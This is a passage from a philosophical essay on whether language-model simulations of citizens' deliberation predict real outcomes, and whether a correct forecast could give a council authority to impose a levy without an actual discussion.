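Many panel members changed their position even though the panel's share held steady, because that share leaves out the undecided. Jang and colleagues report that 35.8 per cent of the panel was undecided at the start and only 3.3 per cent at the end. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. At least about a third of the panel came to a view they had not held before.

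The simulations look a little better when agents can also answer that they reserve judgement. The undecided share then fell in all six models, from 37 to 9 per cent in GPT-4.1-mini. Between 13 and 29 per cent of the agents would have had to answer differently to match the panel's final division into resume, halt and undecided, compared with about 33 per cent when assuming that nobody in the panel would change her answer.

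But a forecaster could guess without a simulation that people will make up their minds by the end of a long event held to reach a decision. Assuming that the undecided would divide in the same proportions as everyone else, she would have been wrong about fewer than 4 per cent of the panel. This is a single poll, and it is easy to pick the right rule of thumb afterwards. Still, if a simulation does worse than such a rule, we have no reason to trust it where the rule fails, as this one would have on tax sharing in New Haven.

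The totals also don't show how individual people made up their minds. Some may have gone from undecided to resuming while others went from resuming to halting. Jang and colleagues could compare only the totals because the organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

They did find one way in which the agents differ from people who listen to each other. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving the argument's source. With no label, 75 per cent of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. The figure was 34 per cent when the argument was attributed to an expert, 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant, and 93 per cent when it was attributed to the agent's own last turn. In every model, agents switched less for a fellow participant's argument than for an unlabelled one, whereas Westwood's evidence suggests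 that people do respond to one another's arguments.

It seems unlikely that the models failed because they were remembering the case instead of simulating it. All six could name the panel's recommendation when asked, but their debates all ended with a majority against it. Giving the reactors an invented name brought none of the models more than two points closer to the panel.

### How far the failure extends

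Jang and colleagues tested only one kind of simulation, and a richer one might do better. They switched off the models' reasoning, the intermediate steps a model can write out before it answers. They gave each Shin-Kori agent five facts about the person it represented. Two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns replaced weeks of study and a three-day session with experts, questions and moderators.

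Some of Flechtner's results cast doubt on whether reasoning alone would be enough. He pools 1,980 runs with five agents each, on twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, using models from five companies, some with reasoning switched on. In 1,320 runs the agents held a discussion, and in the other 660 they only answered a long questionnaire twice. He measures disagreement as the average distance between participants' questionnaire answers. In the real assemblies, this distance fell from 18.8 before discussion to 17.6 after it, while among the agents it rose slightly from about 6.5. The people started with nearly three times as much disagreement as the agents, who had little to reduce.

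Flechtner also uses Niemeyer's measure of whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. For each pair of participants *i* and *j*, it takes the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, *r*(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ), and the correlation between their rankings of the policies, *r*(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ). The group's score is

1 − 2 × the average of |*r*(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − *r*(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)| over all pairs.

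If Ruth and her brother agree closely about what matters in caring for their father (0.8) but not about what to do (0.2), the difference is 0.6 and their score is −0.2. If they then come to agree as closely about what to do, their score rises to 1. They would also score 1 if they disagreed equally about both, so agreement alone does not raise the score.

Human assemblies raised their scores by 0.099 on average. Agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised theirs by 0.029, even though a program that rates the quality of discussion gave their debates about the same ratings as people's. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on contested questions such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

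In a small pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. This raised their starting disagreement above the human level, to 27.7, but did not improve their scores. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had moved further on the policies. An extrapolator therefore can't get a realistic discussion just by making the participants differ more at the start.

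The difference between these failures and Jarrett and colleagues' success may be partly due to the information each model had. Ruth's own account of her nights gives a model much more relevant information than her age and province do. Jarrett and colleagues' model also had an easier task, because it had to predict one reply instead of a whole debate. Nobody has yet shown that a model with a detailed record of each person can predict how her views will develop during a discussion that changes how she understands her needs.

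### What a successful test would need

Researchers should make their forecast before the real discussion and either publish it or seal it. Otherwise the outcome may be in the model's training data. The forecast should cover individuals as well as totals, and researchers should compare it with simple rules, such as assuming that nobody changes their mind or that undecided participants split in the same proportions as the others.

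Testing whether the model captures the effect of talking also requires a human control group. Some participants would discuss the question, while others would receive the same information and write out their thoughts alone. A good simulation should reproduce the difference between the two groups. If both groups reach the same views, the simulated monologues were more accurate than they look, and monological idealization gains some support.

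With many parallel groups from the same population, researchers could also check whether the model predicts both where the groups end up on average and how much they differ. Jang and colleagues' nearly unanimous rooms would fail this test if real Korean groups reached different conclusions.

The hardest part is predicting reasons that nobody gave at the start. Jarrett and colleagues compared criticisms in free text, but their measures did not separate new reasons from ones a person had already given. Flechtner and Jang and colleagues both compared agents' views with people's only on options or considerations that researchers had written. This is common. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 social simulations with language models and found that only 11 included any free text and only four relied mainly on it. They recommend free text partly because it can reveal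 views that researchers did not anticipate.

Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be most useful as a way to collect arguments for people to consider. Their agents produced many arguments, but the researchers could not judge whether real people would make them, because they had no record of what people had argued. They would need transcripts of real discussions. Coders who did not know the forecast could mark each reason or description that first appeared during the discussion, then check how many of these the simulation had produced. They should also count the arguments that only the simulation produced, because a model that lists a thousand arguments will probably include the ones people made.

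Historical cases could provide a stricter test if someone trained a capable model only on text written before the autumn of 1974. Researchers could give it descriptions of the working lives of the women in Farley's class and simulate their discussion many times. The term "sexual harassment" is already in a present-day model's training data, so its use of the term would not be a discovery. A model trained only on the earlier text would have to generate the idea and also identify it, among the other descriptions it generated, as the one the women would adopt.

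## Whether a correctly predicted discussion would bind anyone

Suppose a model passes every such test. The council of Ruth's town uses it and learns that if the hundred adults talked for a year under Habermas's conditions, they would all agree, whoever spoke first, to pay for night nurses through a levy on every household. Since the outcome is already settled, the council skips the discussion and sends out the bills. Ruth's brother has debts and thinks families should look after their own, but the council tells him in a note with his bill that he would have agreed to the levy.

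The note is correct, so his only possible complaint is that the council had no right to charge him based on it.

### Agreements that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin addressed a similar claim in a 1973 essay on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had argued that the just principles for a society are the ones people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know their own class, talents or beliefs. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak kind of contract. Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 if you had asked. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday.

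The predicted brother knows more than the real one, while the Monday owner was ignorant, but a defender of extrapolation can't use that difference to dispense with actual consent. Suppose the owner refuses your $100 because he wrongly thinks the painting is a masterpiece, and would gladly take the money if he knew better. You have a good argument to put to him, but you still may not take the painting and leave the cash unless he actually agrees.

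Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements could help people see that a rule is fair. He imagined two poker players who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. It makes sense to tell him that, before the deal, he would have accepted a rule to throw in any hand played with a short deck. If that rule binds him, it does so because it is fair, not because he would have accepted it.

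A correct forecast that people would accept a council's levy after discussion may be excellent evidence that the levy is fair. For Habermas, who equated a moral norm's rightness with its acceptance in an ideal discourse, it is more than evidence. But the levy's fairness does not settle whether the council may collect it. A neighbour who correctly works out your fair contribution to the poor is not entitled to take it from your account.

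### Manin and Lafont on taking part

In a 1985 essay, published in English in 1987, the French political theorist Bernard Manin gave a reason to care about the missing year. Niesen (2025), reviewing a collection of Manin's work, reads the essay as rejecting Rousseau's idea of a general will that exists before anyone deliberates. For Manin, the source of legitimacy was "not the predetermined will of individuals, but rather the process of its formation". On this view, people come to politics with partial and conflicting wants, and work out what they want as they argue. A law can then be legitimate even if some people still oppose it, because everyone could take part in the deliberation behind it.

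In a later essay, Manin adds that arguing for and against a decision treats the minority with respect. Ruth's brother is now in a minority, and the only answer he got was in a forecast discussion that he wasn't there to hear.

Manin's claim applies to the council's case only with a further premise. If a will formed in deliberation deserves respect because people have examined it thoroughly, the predicted will deserves the same respect, since the model traces that same examination. A follower of Manin who denies the predicted will's authority has to value something else in the process, such as each person's standing as someone the others must try to convince.

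Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who builds on Habermas, defends a view of this kind in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She thinks citizens should be able to see themselves as authors of the laws they live under, and that political equality alone doesn't secure this. One proposal she criticizes would let a randomly chosen panel decide for the public. The panel's views represent the public's at first, but they change once its members have heard experts and argued, for reasons the rest of the public does not have. Lafont calls it blind deference if everyone else must obey the panel anyway. Defenders of such panels reply that the rest of the public would have come to the same view, but those people have no way to check.

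A perfect model could remove that last difficulty, but Lafont's other point, that no shortcut makes a community better than its members, would still apply. In the discussion, Ruth's brother would have changed his mind about what daughters owe their fathers. The council changed his bill without holding the discussion, so he still thinks his sister is shirking, and he will vote for the first candidate who promises to abolish the levy.

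In an earlier chapter, Lafont asked whether the ideal of deliberative democracy is coherent, since it requires decisions to be both deliberative and democratic. The council's levy shows that a decision can meet the first demand without the second, because its content is what the best deliberation would produce, but no citizen had any say in it.

### The exchange between Habermas and Rawls

Habermas and Rawls debated a theorist's version of this shortcut in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019) sets out Habermas's objections. Habermas doubted that the original position captures impartiality. He thought Rawls blurred the difference between whether citizens accept a conception of justice and whether it is justified. He also objected that Rawls gave liberal rights priority over democratic self-government.

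Habermas's complaint about self-government is the one that bears on authority. In Rawls's theory, the people in the original position choose the principles of justice, and later stages apply them to a constitution and then to statutes. Real citizens come in only after the most important arguments are over. Habermas objected that they cannot see the principles as their own work, because a philosopher has already argued the matter on their behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes his claim that he did not design "the basic norms of a well-ordered society on the drafting table". His own theory lists only general kinds of rights, which he calls "unsaturated placeholders", and leaves citizens to give them content.

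Rawls denied that the original position has any authority over citizens. Anyone can enter this thought experiment at any time, and people judge for themselves whether its results convince them. Philosophers have no more say in this than anyone else, and Rawls called the general argument among citizens an "omnilogue". He added that nearly everyone is born under a constitution other people wrote, and that only one generation could ever be free if authorship required being present at the founding. A citizen can be politically autonomous under a constitution she inherited if she understands and endorses it and can help to revise it.

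Rawls's reply is a good answer to Habermas, but it does little to defend the council. Rawls defends the theorist by conceding that her result binds nobody until citizens adopt it, but the council sent the bills before citizens had adopted its result.

Rawls's principle of legitimacy looks more promising. It allows the state to use its power under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "can endorse in light of their common human reason", which does not require that anyone has endorsed them. But the principle concerns the constitution, and Kędziora explains that, on Rawls's account, an ordinary law is legitimate if legislators enact it under the rules of a just constitution, even if the law is not entirely just. The council's levy is probably just, but if the council had no legal power to impose it, then nobody has enacted it and it is not legitimate on this account.

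Habermas's theory of law leads to a similar conclusion. His early statement of discourse ethics used the word "could", which seemed to let a correct forecast stand in for agreement. His theory of law helps with this problem by separating moral norms from legal ones. Morality is a form of knowledge, while law is also a system for getting people to act. A statute is legitimate only if all citizens can agree to it in "a discursive process of legislation that in turn has been legally constituted". This condition still uses "can", but it refers to a process with real rules and offices. So Habermas could accept that a perfect forecast reveals what is morally right and still deny that it makes law.

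Habermas did not leave the content of rights entirely to citizens' discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his placeholders for rights closely resemble a list of civil, political and social rights that the sociologist T. H. Marshall drew up in 1950. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes democratic legitimacy to be the main issue between Habermas and Rawls, and agrees with the complaint that Rawls wrote too little about democratic institutions.

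The demand for authorship can also become too strict. Most people never speak in any debate about the laws they obey, and many who do speak lose. McBride argues in *Democratic ownership and deliberative participation* that democratic ownership requires people to think of themselves as taking part in a form of collective agency. On that view, Ruth's brother need not have won the debate or even spoken in it. But the town must have done something that he can regard as partly his doing, and in this case it did nothing.

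### Deciding for people who cannot take part

The choice between night nurses and a residential home affects Ruth's father more than anyone, but with his dementia he can't follow an argument about it. Habermas has to allow for such people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lets the participants in a real discourse hold "advocatory" discourses, in which they imagine themselves in the positions of absent people. Nobody could assemble everyone a norm affects, and some of them may not be born yet.

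An awkward consequence, according to the encyclopedia, is that in the extreme case two people could hold a discourse on behalf of everyone else, and their conversation would then hardly differ from one person's reasoning. If Ruth and her brother may speak for their father, it is hard to see why a perfect model of him may not do the same, since it would make fewer mistakes about him than they do.

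Habermas therefore has to allow that a result reached in someone's absence sometimes counts, but he can say that an advocate should step in only when the person herself can't take part. Hospitals work roughly this way. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious woman because she would agree, but not if she is awake in the next room and nobody has asked her. If she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, the surgeon should respect it, even if a year of theological reading would have changed her mind. The surgeon relies on what she would agree to because she can't speak, and should judge that by the values she actually holds. Ruth's brother, however, can speak for himself, and the council relied on values he doesn't have yet.

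Some decisions must be made before people can discuss them. If a river is about to flood and a town council must choose which fields to sacrifice, the councillors should use a perfect forecast of what everyone would accept, because it is a better guide than their own guesses. But their power to open the sluice still comes from an office that the town gave them and can take away, and they will have to answer afterward for how they used it.

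Ruth's need for sleep is less sudden than a flood but just as real. The council could use its existing budget to pay for nurses for six months and set a date for a public decision. This costs something if the town later refuses, but it spares Ruth the wait, which is one of the main drawbacks of a long reflection.

Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law, suggests a defence of the council that doesn't depend on consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. This is why it makes sense to follow a pharmacist's instructions about a dose. If everyone in the town has good reason to support the levy, Ruth's brother acts better on that reason by paying than by relying on his own judgement.

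Raz adds the condition that deciding correctly must matter at least as much as deciding for oneself. Few people would let even a perfect model choose whom they marry. Decisions about the care of old people fall between choosing a dose of medicine and choosing a spouse. The town could sensibly let an expert set the rate of the levy. It would find it harder to hand over the question of whether Ruth's nights are its business at all, because the answer partly determines what kind of neighbours and relatives people there will be.

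### When the simulated participants are persons

The argument so far treats the forecast as a calculation. But if the forecast needs so much detail that each simulated adult thinks and feels as a person does, then a real discussion has taken place. A hundred people have given one another reasons, and some have changed their minds. They have formed a common will in the way Manin required, and it may well bind those simulated people.

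It is much less clear that the predicted discussion binds the originals. The simulated Ruth shares all of Ruth's memories up to the moment of copying, so she is arguably bound by the promises Ruth had made by then. If Ruth had promised to forgive her brother's loan, perhaps neither woman may go back on that promise. But what one of them does after the copying does not commit the other, just as a woman cannot sign a contract for her twin.

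Their situations also differ. If the simulated Ruth knows she is a simulation, she is agreeing to a levy she will never pay, for nurses who will visit someone else. If she doesn't know, the people running the model have hidden the most important fact about her life from her. She would be free to question any assertion, but it would not occur to her to ask whether she was a copy. Either way, the simulated discussion is not quite the one the town would have held.

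The real townspeople could make the copies their delegates by agreeing beforehand to accept whatever the copies decide. The copies would be unusually good delegates, since they know what the people they represent care about. The decision would then get its authority from the real townspeople's agreement.

The simulated copies also have moral claims. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "mind crime" for the possibility of a machine creating conscious simulations and then mistreating or deleting them. If predicting what a tired Ruth would say requires a simulation that is tired too, the simulated Ruth has to get up every night for a simulated father, and switching off the simulation may amount to killing her.

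Ruth might consent to all this before she is copied, and the copy would remember consenting. But someone who volunteers for a medical trial can still leave it. The organizers would owe the simulated Ruth at least the same chance, which she can't use unless they tell her she is in a simulation. They would presumably also owe her some kind of life afterwards.

A cautious designer who wanted 300 runs, each with a hundred adults, would create 30,000 people to find out what a hundred think. A rule permitting such runs would affect those 30,000 more than anyone else, so under principle (U) they too would have to be able to accept it. The designer might avoid creating anyone by using a cruder model, but then nobody would have held the discussion.

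### Orienting citizens without deciding for them

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that there is a collective will for a perfect model to find. One of their examples has seven voters and three options, which could be the plans for Ruth's town:

- Four voters rank the nurses first, a wage for carers second and the residential home third.
- Two rank the wage first, the home second and the nurses third.
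- One ranks the home first, the wage second and the nurses third.

If only first choices count, the nurses win with four of the seven. If each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, the wage wins by 9 points to 8. Either way of counting is defensible. A forecaster who knew all seven rankings still could not report what the group wants until somebody chose how to count them. Revel and Pénigaud add that people may vote differently in public than in secret, and that neither vote is a better guide to what they really want.

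This argument does not apply to the council's levy, because everyone would end up supporting it. The authors' other objections still apply. They imagine someone asking why a government should not replace voting, which measures what people want imperfectly, with a more sensitive instrument. Isaac Asimov described such a system in his 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who will govern.

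Revel and Pénigaud answer that everyone can see how a vote counts and knows that everyone else can see it too. People can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand. Citizens also need to be able to contest a decision and hold somebody responsible for it. A language model can produce plausible reasons for almost anything, but it bears no liability and does not hold to a principle as an official can.

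A perfect model might overcome some of these problems, such as present models' tendency to invent facts. Another objection gets stronger as the model improves. People normally authorize an expert conditionally, and can withdraw their trust when she fails. If they come to regard a machine's judgement as superior to anyone's, nobody can resist it, and their authorization becomes unconditional. A ruler who claims to embody perfectly what the people want can also treat his opponents as confused about their own will. The note to Ruth's brother is a mild example of this. Revel and Pénigaud think some gap between a people and any description of them protects their freedom, because they can still say the description is wrong.

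They would still use machine-made summaries to suggest a direction without prescribing how to get there. In their proposed system, each person writes freely about a question while a language model offers facts, objections and other people's testimony. A model then summarizes where people agree and where they can't. The summary belongs in what Habermas calls the informal public sphere, where people discover problems and form opinions. Parliaments and courts, which have to justify what they do, would continue to make the binding decisions. The summary is legitimate only if people recognize themselves in it and endorse it, and they remain free to reject it.

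The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Revel and Pénigaud admit. The participants never meet, so no group forms that could take responsibility for the result. Politicians could use a summary to justify plans they already had. A summary meant only to inform a decision may also end up determining it. If every councillor who departs from the summary loses her seat, the summary binds the council in practice, whatever its official status.

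### When people hear the reasons

Suppose the council withdraws the bills and instead sends everyone the arguments that would have persuaded them. The townspeople read them, question the councillors for a month, and vote for the levy. The levy now has the same authority it would have had if a neighbour had proposed it with the same arguments and they had voted for it. The forecast was still useful, because it saved them eleven months and reassured each of them that the others could be persuaded.

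An announced forecast can sometimes make itself true. If the townspeople voted for the levy only because the forecast said they would, their acceptance counts for less. The council could check by giving half the town the arguments without the forecast. If support is much lower in that half, the forecast, rather than the arguments, persuaded many people in the other half.

Some reasons also lose their force in a summary. In the predicted year, Ruth's brother might have changed his mind in the ninth month, when she described one particular night and he could tell that she wasn't saying it to win. The council can only tell him in its letter that his sister is exhausted, which he has known for years, so he may read it and refuse.

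A perfect model would have predicted this refusal as well. The two predictions are consistent, because what he would want after a year of talking can differ from what he would say after reading a letter. The council might dismiss his refusal as the less informed of his two answers, and David Estlund offers an argument for doing so in *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his example, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that because it would be wrong of him to refuse, his refusal does not release him from her authority.

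That seems right about the crash, where the wounded need help immediately and someone has to coordinate it. It could apply to the town if Ruth were about to collapse, but then her need would justify the council's action, and anyone could have established that need without a forecast. It does not apply to a choice between nurses and a wage for carers, because a person can refuse either without doing wrong. If the townspeople vote the levy down, the council must not collect it.

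They would still have good reason to keep talking, since they know their disagreement would end. The council would have reason not to sell the building the nurses would need. Ruth's brother could treat the forecast like a warning from an old friend who has usually been right about him.

He might also refuse to talk because he knows how the talk would end. The altruist who declines to read Carlsmith's novel is protecting the person she is now, and he may likewise not want to become the man who would pay the levy gladly. Revel and Pénigaud quote the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who suspects that people who saw a formula for all their wants might stop wanting anything. A right not to be persuaded is easy to defend when only the person who claims it bears the consequences. Here Ruth bears most of them, so she can fairly ask her brother to come and hear her out.
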